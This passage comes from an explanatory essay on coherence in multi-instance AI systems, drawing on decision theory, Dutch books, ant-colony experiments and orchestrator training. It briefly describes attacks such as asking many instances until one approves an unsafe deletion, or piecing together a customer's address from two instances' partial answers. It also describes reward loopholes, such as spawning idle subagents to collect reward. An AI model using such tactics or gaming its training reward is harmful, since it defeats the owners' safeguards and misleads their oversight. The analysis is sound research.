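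Multiplying the two instances' odds and taking the square root avoids this. It gives 0.5 before the test and 0.8 after it, whichever step comes first. But unlike simple averaging, this method can give different answers when someone divides a possibility into finer ones. Where possible, it is better for the instances to share their evidence instead of their conclusions.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

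The problem gets worse when instances differ in both beliefs and values. Suppose the next version of a currency library, due out soon, will improve either its speed or its security, but not both. Two instances have to decide whether the shop should adopt it now.

Instance 1 cares only about speed, and Instance 2 cares only about security. Each gives a probability of 0.9 that the release will bring the improvement it wants, and gives adoption a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Adoption therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 for both. Keeping the shop's present code has a certain utility of 0.7 for both, so they agree to adopt the library.

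A system that averaged the two instances' probabilities and utilities separately would decide against adopting the release, even though both instances prefer to adopt it. The average probability that the release improves speed is 0.5. The average utility of adoption is also 0.5 whichever improvement arrives, since one instance assigns that outcome 1 and the other assigns it 0. Adoption is therefore worth 0.5 to the system, which is less than the safe option.

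Changing the weights helps only if the system favours one instance heavily. If it gives a probability $p$ that speed will improve, and gives instance 1's values a weight of $w$ and instance 2's a weight of $1-w$, adoption is worth

$$pw+(1-p)(1-w).$$

With equal weights on the two instances' values, adoption is worth 0.5 whatever $p$ is. Even if the system uses instance 1's probability of 0.9, it has to give that instance's values more than 75% of the weight for adoption to beat the safe option. If the safe option were worth 0.89 to both instances, the weight would have to exceed 98.75%. The closer the two options are in value to each instance, the more closely the system has to copy one of them.

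The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this is a general problem for methods that combine beliefs and values separately. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that Harsanyi's result fails when members have different subjective probabilities. If their beliefs and values differ enough, a coherent group can respect all their unanimous preferences only by following a single member, if at all.

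However, the system probably should not respect this agreement. If both instances assigned the same probability $p$ to speed improving, adoption would be worth $p$ to instance 1 and $1-p$ to instance 2. These values add up to 1, while the safe option is worth 1.4 to the two of them together, so no shared belief could make both prefer adoption. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the release, and economists call such agreement spurious unanimity.

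The theorem is therefore less troubling when members disagree because they have read different things. Instances running the same weights probably disagree mostly for that reason, so a shared log could bring their probabilities together, and Harsanyi's theorem would then apply. Instances of different models may still disagree after reading the same text.

### A committee that needs unanimity

A system can avoid weighting its members' preferences by changing course only when every member agrees. *Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, argues that such committees model some systems better than a single utility function does. Its main example is a financial market, in which a trade needs the consent of everyone taking part.

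Suppose one member of a two-person committee wants pepperoni on a shared pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Whichever topping they have, the member who prefers it blocks a swap, so the committee keeps it. The committee never trades in a circle, so the simple money pump does not work on it. But it has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that it neither prefers one topping nor regards the two as equally good. It refuses to swap even when offered a penny, which it would accept in either direction if it regarded them as equal.

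Some AI systems already work through vetoes. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a product with more than 50 agents, in which planners, executors and critics have conflicting aims and a critic can reject any work. In the paper, "coherence" means that these rivals all find the result acceptable. The paper reports that over 522 sessions with real users, the system caught more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. These are a company's figures for its own product. They measure reliability, and a system whose work passes every critic could still have incomplete preferences.

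Four years after his essay, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that a committee with incomplete preferences usually misses gains that its members could get by signing a contract that makes the committee's preferences more complete.

In one example, John and David share a cheese pizza and receive three offers to swap whatever they have for a random topping, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could therefore end up with mushroom even when the offers would have let them reach pepperoni through anchovy. Before the offers start, John promises to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises, with some probability, to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose that probability so that they are as likely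 to end up with anchovy as they were before the promises.

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. Then the right probability for David's promise is 2/3, and the chances of ending with each pizza are as follows.

| Final pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without the contract | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
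| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. This raises each member's expected utility from about 3.23 to 3.28. Whether or not David's promise takes effect, a utility function can now describe the committee's choices. Before the contract, no utility function could, because the committee preferred pepperoni to mushroom but had no preference between anchovy and either of them.

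Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any committee that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that coherent members have an incentive to become, in effect, a single expected utility maximiser.

### Whether instances could sign the contract

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out themselves.

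The members have to agree about which offers are likely. In the example, David gives up some anchovy in return for John giving up some mushroom, and the 2/3 figure makes the exchange fair only if the toppings are equally common. If David expected many offers of pepperoni and very few of anchovy, he would reject the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members with different beliefs could use bets or insurance to reach a deal, but they do not work out how.

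The members also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. During trading, neither accepts a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one later. If they did look ahead while trading, the value of each pizza would change as the offers ran out and as they learned what people were offering, so the contract would have to be a policy that covered all these situations. The members also have to settle on one contract, but many contracts could make both of them better off, and they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

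Context-bound instances would also have trouble keeping the promise. Suppose a security checker agrees in the morning to stop vetoing a certain kind of change. By the afternoon another instance has replaced it and may never have read the deal. The system would need software that enforces the contract, or instructions that every later checker follows. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument fits best where a designer or a training process sets the members' preferences in advance, which naturally describes a multi-instance system. But in that case the developer gets the gains by redesigning the system, and the instances do not have to bargain.

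Critics of the argument object that a single agent with incomplete preferences need not contain members who could strike a deal. This objection is serious when the argument is about one mind, but it matters less for a multi-instance system, because the instances are real and may hold vetoes.

Markets are a harder case for Wentworth and Lorell. Traders have lawyers, enforceable contracts and strong incentives to find gains. Yet Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most economists don't think a single utility function can describe most real markets. They reply that either the economists are wrong or someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But arranging those contracts may usually cost more than it earns. The argument shows that incomplete preferences can give members a reason to bargain, but not that they will reach a bargain.

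### Ants that choose a nest together

A coherent whole can also have incoherent parts. The best evidence comes from *Temnothorax* ants, whose small colonies choose a new nest together. A scout that finds a promising site leads other ants to it, and they may lead others in turn. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the colony speeds up the move by carrying its remaining members there.

Biologists have tested these ants with decoys. In these tests, an animal chooses between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. The experimenter then adds a decoy, a third nest that is similar to one of the two but clearly worse. An animal with consistent preferences would ignore the decoy, but many animals, including humans, shift towards the option it resembles.

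An early experiment tested only whole ant colonies. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests, and adding decoys had no effect. The experiment didn't show whether single ants would also be unaffected by decoys. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same choice to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The isolated ants preferred a different good nest depending on which decoy they had met, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same.

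Colonies also handle many options better than lone ants do. Science News describes an experiment in which ants chose among eight nests, four good and four poor. Lone ants picked a good nest half the time, no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two nests, but the colony settled on a good one.

The likely explanation is that no ant in a colony has to compare all the nests. An ant that has visited only one nest cannot be influenced by how that nest looks beside a decoy. It only has to recruit more eagerly for a better nest, and the colony compares nests through competition between groups of recruits. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested whether colonies and lone ants differ in this way. Decision times support this explanation. According to *Nest attributes influence choice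 accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, a lone ant takes longer to choose between similar nests than between different ones, as it would if it were comparing them, whereas a colony takes less time.

This suggests that the shop could choose a currency library by having each subagent examine one library and score it on a common scale, instead of comparing pairs. Such scores can't form a cycle, so a narrow context would help make the system coherent. This would work only if the instances used the scale in the same way. Natural selection may have ensured that for ants, but nobody has guaranteed it for language models.

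A colony that ignores decoys has passed one test of rationality, but much of expected utility theory remains untested in colonies. Colonies choose more accurately than lone ants when two nests differ slightly, but less accurately when the difference is large, probably because recruitment can commit a colony to a poor site before many ants have seen the better one.

### Traders that bid at random

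Markets provide a more extreme example. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory, strategy or aim. Each buyer had a value for the goods, each seller had a cost, and a buyer and seller traded whenever a bid met an offer.

In one version, a rule stopped the random programs from trading at a loss, so buyers could not bid more than the good was worth to them and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. That rule alone raised the market's efficiency to nearly 100%, meaning the traders collected almost all the possible gains from trade. Human traders did about equally well. Without the rule, the programs did worse.

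Suppose a seller's cost is 5, one buyer values the item at 9 and another values it at 3. Under the rule, the second buyer can never bid more than 3 and the seller can never ask for less than 5, so they cannot trade. If any trade happens, the item goes to the buyer who values it at 9. Without the rule, the second buyer might pay 6 for something worth 3 to it, and the trade would destroy 2 units of value.

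Efficiency is a weaker property than coherence. An efficient market has used up the gains from trade but may still have no single utility function, as Wentworth argued in his first essay. Gode and Sunder's result also depended on traders having fixed values that the software enforcing the limit could read, and an AI instance's values are rarely so easy to check.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

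Averaging and voting reduce errors that instances make independently. If five instances each judge correctly with probability 0.7 whether a dependency is safe, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability 0.84. When instances estimate a number, some estimates are too high and others too low, so averaging partly cancels the errors.

Shared errors do not cancel. If each of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

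$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.3$, averaging the guesses of four instances cuts the variance to 47.5% of its original value, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 30.7%. Adding more instances can't bring it below 30%. If the instances also share a bias, such as a tendency to guess too high, averaging does not reduce it.

In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the probabilities from separate sessions were incoherent because the probability of the whole differed from the sum of the probabilities of its parts. If that gap came from random variation between sessions, averaging many sessions would shrink it. If the model systematically gives too much probability to combined events, averaging would leave the gap but make it easier to measure.

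Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested this with language models by creating several reports that all repeated the same misleading cue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate kept the shared error. Checking each claim against the original record worked far better. With that check, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter model that lacked it by 68 percentage points, even though the larger model had four attempts. Han designed the task so that the record would determine the correct answer, and both models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

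Sasaki and Pratt's ant colonies avoid the decoy effect even though it is a systematic error that lone ants share. Most ants in a colony never see both the decoy and the nests whose comparison it distorts, so they never form the mistaken preference. If a thousand lone ants had each inspected all three nests and then voted, the decoy would probably have swayed the vote. Similarly, a hundred instances that all read one misleading note will probably repeat its mistake, but instances that examine the evidence separately before any of them reads the note may catch it.

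## How disagreement between instances can be exploited

Averaging, voting and vetoes turn several views into one before the system acts. In many systems, each instance instead acts on its own view. An outsider may then be able to profit where those views differ.

### A couple with one bank account

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen discussed a husband and wife who each have coherent beliefs but disagree about how likely an event is. A bookmaker can sell a bet on the event to the spouse who thinks it more likely, buy the same bet from the other at a lower price, and keep the difference whatever happens.

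Christensen used the case of the couple against a popular argument about one person's beliefs over time. If someone expects their probabilities to change for reasons other than new evidence, a bookmaker can sell them a bet today and buy it back later for less. Many philosophers concluded from this that such a person is irrational. Christensen replied that if a sure loss doesn't oblige spouses to agree, it doesn't oblige a person to agree with their later self either. For example, most people are certain today of what they had for breakfast and expect to have forgotten it in a year. A bookmaker could make money from that, but forgetting isn't irrational. Christensen did not object to Dutch books against the beliefs that one person has at one time.

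Instances that run at the same time resemble the spouses, and a new instance that takes over a task without its predecessor's context resembles the person who forgets. If Christensen is right, a sure loss to the system does not show that any instance reasoned badly. But the spouses still lose their money, so the owner of a multi-instance system has reason to care how such losses arise.

### Sixteen cents from one budget

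Suppose the shop's system protects itself against currency changes by trading tickets that pay $1 if the euro falls this month. Instance A has read a bank's forecast and gives the fall a probability of 0.6. Instance B has read the latest trade figures and gives it 0.4. A trader sells A a ticket for 58 cents and buys an identical one from B for 42 cents. Each instance expects to gain 2 cents from its trade.

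| | The euro falls | The euro does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys at 58 cents** | +42 cents | −58 cents |
| **B sells at 42 cents** | −58 cents | +42 cents |
| **Shared budget** | −16 cents | −16 cents |

The trader makes 16 cents without knowing anything about the euro.

Andrews and Sarkar have a general formula for such profits. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per dollar staked is

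$$\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$ (negative for a bet against it) and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For A and B, the best the trader can do is stake 50 cents on the fall at B's odds and 50 cents against it at A's, for a sure profit of 10 cents. The formula also gives the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Here that distance is 0.1, because A and B would each have to move that far to meet at 0.5. Adding questions can never lower the figure, so a trader who can put more questions to more instances never does worse.

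The trader could rarely exploit disagreement between two instances that had read exactly the same text. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each prompt five times, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same all five times. Averaging the answers made them only slightly more coherent, but asking about all fourteen events in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. The profits in their study are only a measure, since nobody could trade with the models.

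Conflicting preferences can also cost the shop money. In the cycle among currency libraries, one instance prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Suppose the shop has a licence for A, and each instance will pay $1 for a swap it likes. A vendor offers the third instance C in exchange for A, then the second instance B in exchange for C, then the first instance A in exchange for B. The shop ends up with its original licence and has spent $3.

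This is the textbook money pump, which fails against a person who looks ahead. Gustafsson says that even coherent agents need foresight to avoid exploitation in an endless series of offers. Context-bound instances are easier to exploit. The third instance would have no reason to pay for C if it knew that the shop would soon return to offer A, but it sees only the first offer.

### What the loss depends on

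Both examples assume that the instances spend from one account, that each is authorized to trade, that outsiders can deal with more than one of them, and that nothing checks one instance's trades against another's.

If A and B have no common account and work for different owners, the trader still earns 16 cents, but neither owner suffers a sure loss. If the euro falls, A's owner gains 42 cents and B's loses 58. If it doesn't, A's owner loses 58 cents and B's gains 42. The trader is a middleman who charges two agents with different opinions for bringing them together. A and B would have done better to trade directly at 50 cents, when each would have expected to gain 10 cents, but using a middleman doesn't make either of them irrational. The argument therefore cannot establish that A and B form one agent, because one of its premises is that they share their losses.

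Christensen (1996) reports the old objection that no bookmaker can force anyone to bet. This objection carries less weight for AI instances, since many of them answer anyone's questions and a developer may instruct them to quote prices. Preventing any one trader from reaching two instances doesn't help much. If one customer sells A a ticket for 58 cents and an unrelated customer buys one from B for 42, the shop loses the same 16 cents, even though neither customer has a guaranteed profit or knows about the other.

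A contradiction can also go unexploited because it is too hard to find. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes *logical induction*, an approach in which beliefs count as rational if traders with limited computing power can't exploit them. This is a more realistic standard for a system whose contradictions are spread across thousands of linked questions.

If only the orchestrator may trade, and A and B merely advise it, their disagreement costs nothing by itself. Spending limits help less, but they cap the loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that anyone who has found a Dutch book can make the loss as large as they like by multiplying the stakes. If each instance may trade no more than ten tickets, the loss in the euro example is at most $1.60.

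A limit based on wealth may be too loose. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a single predictor whose present forecast differs from the one it expects to make after an update. Under the paper's betting protocol, which limits the predictor's liability, the largest share of its wealth that a trader can take as a sure loss is

$$\frac{D}{1+D},$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two forecasts, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. With $D=0.2$, a sixth of the predictor's wealth is at risk. The paper adds that such a loss doesn't show that either forecast is inaccurate, much as Christensen's case doesn't show that either spouse is wrong.

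An instance can also protect itself by changing its price after every sale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence using a hypothetical market maker that does this. If A and B both set prices this way, the trader could guarantee only about 4 cents, on the paper's scale, before both prices reached 0.5. The trader could guarantee more from a gap of the same size near certainty, such as about 14 cents from probabilities of 0.99 and 0.79.

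The remaining problem is that nothing checks the instances' trades against each other. The simplest check is netting, in which software matches the instances' orders before any leave the system. When A wants to buy a ticket and B wants to sell one, the software cancels both orders, and the outside trader earns nothing. Adding up the positions after both trades would reveal the loss but not prevent it.

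### What B learns from the log

A shared log would not stop B from selling a ticket for less than A paid for it. Suppose B reads that A has just bought a ticket for 58 cents, and the trader offers B 42 cents for it. B still gives the fall a probability of 0.4, so it values the ticket at 40 cents. The 58 cents are gone whether or not B sells, so B should accept the offer, given its own probability.

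B might instead treat A's purchase as evidence. If it assumes that A had good reasons, it could raise its own probability to 0.5 and turn down the offer. The log then prevents the loss, but only because B has changed its belief.

The log could also come with a rule against any trade that completes a sure loss. A and B could then keep their opinions, and the system would keep the ticket, which might lose 58 cents or gain 42.

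However, such a rule can also block a reasonable sale. A single agent might buy the ticket on Monday, read alarming trade figures on Tuesday, lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and sell for 42 cents. It would lose 16 cents without having done anything wrong. The trader couldn't have counted on this profit, because the figures might have raised the agent's probability instead. A rule against locking in losses would make the agent keep a ticket that it had good reason to sell. In the shop, B's trade figures may also give the system good reason to sell. The rule would work better if it blocked the sale only until A and B had read each other's sources.

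### Three hats

The euro instances start with different evidence and don't think about how the others will act. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) asks whether a bookmaker could exploit even a team whose members reason perfectly and share a goal, an account and starting probabilities.

Three players in the dark each put on a hat that is black or white, as decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible combinations include both colours, so every player assigns a probability of 3/4 to the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. The team therefore pays a bookmaker $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the claim is true. When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. Whatever the colours, at least one player sees two matching hats and now assigns the claim a probability of 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $2,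 which is a fair price for that player. If the player sells, the team loses $1 for certain, apparently without anyone making a mistake.

Rabinowicz devised the story as a paradox, but the two philosophers then found a flaw in it. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects any other player who sees the same to sell. If the hats are not all the same colour, the other two players each see both colours, so they know the ticket will pay $4 and refuse to sell it. Alice would be the only seller, and her sale would cost the team $2. If all three hats match, the others are as willing to sell as she is. Her offer therefore changes the outcome only when it loses the team money, so she should not make it. Since everyone can reason like this, the bookmaker can't rely on finding a seller.

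The coordinator from the theory of teams would foresee the same problem. If only Alice may sell, and she does so whenever she sees matching hats, the team breaks even on average on the second trade. If two players may sell under the same rule, the team loses an average of 50 cents, and if all three may, it loses an average of $1. The loss grows because each additional seller gives the bookmaker another chance to find someone who lacks the information to refuse.

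Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that this defence does not work for the married couple. Only one spouse would sell at the bookmaker's price, so that spouse cannot leave the sale to someone else, and the same is true of instance B in the euro example. Alice's reasoning also requires her to know how many others the bookmaker is approaching and what they will do, and a context-bound instance usually knows neither.

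### Rules that depend on the past

A system can also lose money because it has no preference between two options. Suppose the shop has a hosting contract, and another host offers better privacy but slower pages. The system's preferences between the two are incomplete, like the pizza committee's. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. A vendor offers to swap the shop's contract for the more private one, and then to swap that one for a version of the original with worse support. The system has no objection to either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with a worse contract than it started with.

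Thornley notes that the system's preferences don't force it to accept, and proposes a rule that removes the danger: an agent should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the system would refuse the inferior version of the contract because it had already given up the original. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump that relies on preferential gaps, and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

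A multi-instance system can follow this rule only if its log records what the system has given up. When the second offer arrives, the shop has the private contract, and an instance that knows only this has no reason to refuse. Two systems with the same contract and preferences may therefore respond differently to the same offer, because one of them earlier gave up something better than the offer.

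The rule also stops B from selling in the euro example. When A bought the ticket, it turned down the option of not trading, which would have left the budget unchanged. Selling for 42 cents would leave the budget 16 cents down for certain, which is worse than not trading. As with the rule against completing a sure loss, the system should make an exception for new evidence.

When the instances' preferences form a cycle, the rule can overrule one of them. After the shop has given up library A for C, the vendor offers B. The shop once had A, according to the log, and the first instance prefers A to B, so the rule blocks the swap. The shop ends up with C and has spent only $1, but the second instance wanted B. This does not contradict Thornley's claim, because cyclic preferences are not transitive.

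Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the idea by distinguishing two levels of protection. An *unexploitable* agent's preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An *opportunistic* agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Petersen proves that an agent that never looks ahead is still unexploitable if outcomes don't depend on chance and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Instances that see only the current offer could therefore be safe from forced losses, but they could still end up with the inferior hosting contract. To avoid this, Petersen's rule has the agent compare whole plans instead of single swaps. The agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that were strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. He shows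 that this rule is enough even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

Wentworth and Lorell had claimed the opposite, that incomplete preferences lead an agent to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. In the discussion below Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen likens such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it never preferred hay and might choose water next time.

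They agree about what the agent does but describe it differently. In the shop, one instance might write a plan into the log that favours the private host, and later instances would follow it. During that project, an observer could explain the system's choices with a single ranking. In the next project, the plan might favour the faster host. Petersen's theorems also cover unforeseen offers, which can settle some choices that the system had left open. But if the available contracts fall into two families, and the system can compare contracts only within a family, there will always be at least two contracts it has to choose between arbitrarily. Avoiding loss therefore does not force the system to complete its preferences.

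### One set of beliefs or one set of prices

A's purchase at 58 cents makes sense to anyone who gives the euro's fall a probability of at least 0.58, and B's sale at 42 cents makes sense to anyone who gives it at most 0.42. No single probability justifies both trades. More generally, if a system is willing to make any trade on a finite list in any quantity, a trader can combine those trades into a sure loss for the system if and only if no single assignment of probabilities justifies them all.

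To avoid a sure loss, the system therefore has to make trades that fit at least one consistent set of probabilities. No instance has to believe those probabilities, and the system does not have to choose between sets that fit. Suppose A and B keep their opinions, and the software allows a trade only if both approve. The system will then buy tickets at 40 cents or less and sell them at 60 cents or more. None of those trades has an expected loss at any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so no trader can guarantee a profit against the system. Like the committees that act only unanimously, the system will miss some good trades at prices in between.

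So avoiding a guaranteed loss requires the system's trades to be consistent with each other, which a developer can arrange without making the instances agree. But consistent trades can still lose money on average. If the bank's forecast and the trade figures together would justify a probability of 0.8, a system that sells tickets at 60 cents loses an average of 20 cents on each one. It would discover this only if one instance read both documents.

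### Asking until one instance agrees

Disagreement can be exploited without tickets or prices. Suppose a contractor wants permission to delete the shop's old price column, which is in fact unsafe. Each instance that reviews the request has a probability of 0.1 of approving it by mistake. If the contractor can ask ten instances separately and needs only one approval, and the instances' mistakes are independent, the chance of getting it is

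$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

The bookmaker in Bovens and Rabinowicz's general argument also offers a bet to the whole group and makes it with the first member who accepts.

Repeating the request word for word would probably work less well than this calculation implies, because Andrews and Sarkar found that identical prompts mostly produce identical answers. But the contractor can vary the request. The forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

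An instance that approves the request after nine others have refused is in Alice's position. The contractor's repeated requests are evidence against the deletion, but the instance cannot use that evidence if the earlier refusals exist only in other contexts. The shop could record every refusal and let it stand until someone produces new evidence. The chance of a mistaken approval would then be close to the 10% risk from a single review. This rule also depends on the past, and it has a similar drawback because a mistaken refusal would stand too.

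Instances can also jointly reveal information that each is trying to protect. Suppose someone wants a customer's address. One support instance shares the street name because it considers that harmless without the house number. Another will confirm the house number but not the street. Someone who talks to both learns the whole address, although either policy would have protected it if both instances had followed it.

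Disagreement between instances can cause losses even when no outsider exploits it. Suppose one instance working on a shop's code prefers to round the price of each item, and another prefers to round the total. Each may rewrite the other's code whenever it finds it, believing the change is an improvement, and the shop pays for the computing time.

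## What pushes the whole system towards coherence

The two instances that keep rewriting each other's rounding code will stop only if the resulting loss leads to a change. Training, a developer, an orchestrator or competition between firms could produce that change. Each responds to a score, such as whether the tests pass or how much money is left. The effect of each on coherence depends on whose performance the score measures, what changes when the score is bad, and whether a contradiction lowers the score even if the task succeeds.

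### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach its model Kimi K2.5 to direct a swarm of subagents. Moonshot scored the model's attempts at tasks and adjusted its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the Kimi website, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that this training changed only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed weights from an earlier stage of training, and the training process treated their reports as outside information, like the contents of a web page. Moonshot did this partly because training everything together can be unstable, and partly to avoid the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out who deserves credit for a result. Whether the final answer is right or wrong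 doesn't show which subagents did their part well.

The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, since it might otherwise learn to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counted toward the reward.

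Suppose one subagent reports that a company has nine directors and another reports eleven. An orchestrator that notices the conflict and checks will give the right answer more often than one that doesn't, so training favours checking. But this training doesn't make either subagent more accurate or consistent.

Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure called critical steps:

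$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

For each stage $t$, the number of critical steps is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents, which then take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the four instances took 21 in all. If the two faster subagents duplicate each other's work or reach opposite conclusions, the count is still 11. The measure penalises delay, and most contradictions between subagents cause no delay until someone has to resolve them.

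Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, use an objective that does register wasted work. Their orchestrator should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}-\lambda\,\text{Cost}\big],$$

where the first term is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the cost can include tokens, time or money. Under this objective, a shop job that succeeds after ten rounds of rewriting scores lower than one that succeeds at once.

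Two methods improve the orchestrator. The first trains its weights to copy the decisions in expert examples, which makes it more coherent only if the experts were coherent. The second leaves the weights unchanged and has another model read the records of past attempts, including their results and costs, and edit the orchestrator's instructions. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, these edits cut the average cost by 18.5% and slightly raised the success rate. Because this improvement is only in the instructions, an instance that starts without the edited text behaves as before.

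Developers can also train the subagents and freeze the main agent, as *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes in its survey. In one method, a search subagent receives a reward of 1 if the main agent answers correctly from the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. The subagent learns to supply what helps that particular main agent answer correctly, including whatever makes up for its weaknesses.

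### One reward and one set of weights

OpenAI's agents sometimes train together. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He attributed the later success mainly to more general and more powerful models, but didn't say what else had changed.

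Published methods give a better idea of how joint training can work. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods that train a lead agent together with its subagents, or one model in two roles. In the simplest scheme, the whole team earns one reward and every decision gets equal credit. If all the instances run on the same weights $\theta$, the adjustment after an attempt is roughly

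$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ (R-\bar R)\sum_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(a_i(t)\mid x_i(t)\big).$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, $\bar R$ is its average reward over several attempts at the same task, and $a_i(t)$ is instance $i$'s output when its context window contained $x_i(t)$. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely. The update makes every output in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward was above average, and less likely if it was below. When only the orchestrator learns, as in Kimi K2.5, the sum covers only the orchestrator's outputs.

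Suppose the shop's system attempts the price-column job eight times and succeeds six times, so the average reward is 0.75. Every output gets a credit of 0.25 if its attempt succeeded and −0.75 if it failed. In one of the failures, the checkout subagent posted a warning and the database subagent deleted the column anyway. Training makes both outputs less likely, although the warning was right. Over many jobs, training should still favor warnings, because teams that post them succeed more often. But the signal is weak, and Zhang argues that it can weaken further as the number of decisions grows.

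Equal credit also lets an instance share in the reward while contributing almost nothing. Zhang describes the opposite problem too, where a critic's warning that a plan will fail saves a 1,500-step attempt but gets no more credit than routine chatter. The C3 method tries to correct this by replacing a message with alternatives and estimating how the result would have changed. It was the only method of its kind among the 84 works Zhang retained. It takes a lot of computation because it has to examine many alternatives.

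Although the team earns the reward, training adjusts weights that every instance uses, so pressure on the system changes each instance. If the model learns a habit such as reading the shared notes before deleting anything, an instance has that habit even when it works alone. Training can make the database subagent more likely to check whether a column is still in use, but it cannot supply the fact that a script in this particular shop still uses it.

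Joint training may also affect what instances aim at. If the team earns the same reward whichever instance fixes a bug, training does not favour an instance that tries to fix it itself. Training should therefore favour shared aims, like those of the twins who were both happy as long as either got what she wanted. Rewarding individual contributions reduces free-riding but could also teach instances to compete for credit.

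A team reward penalises contradictions only when they lead to worse results, so two instances can disagree about next month's exchange rate throughout training if no task depends on it. Some methods in Zhang's survey reward agreement more directly, by turning exchanges that won majority support into training data. This penalises disagreement even when the dissenter is right, so it could make a system more consistent but less accurate. A related danger arises when one language model scores another from the same family, because the two can shift in the same way until the score carries no information.

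### Developers who see the conflicts

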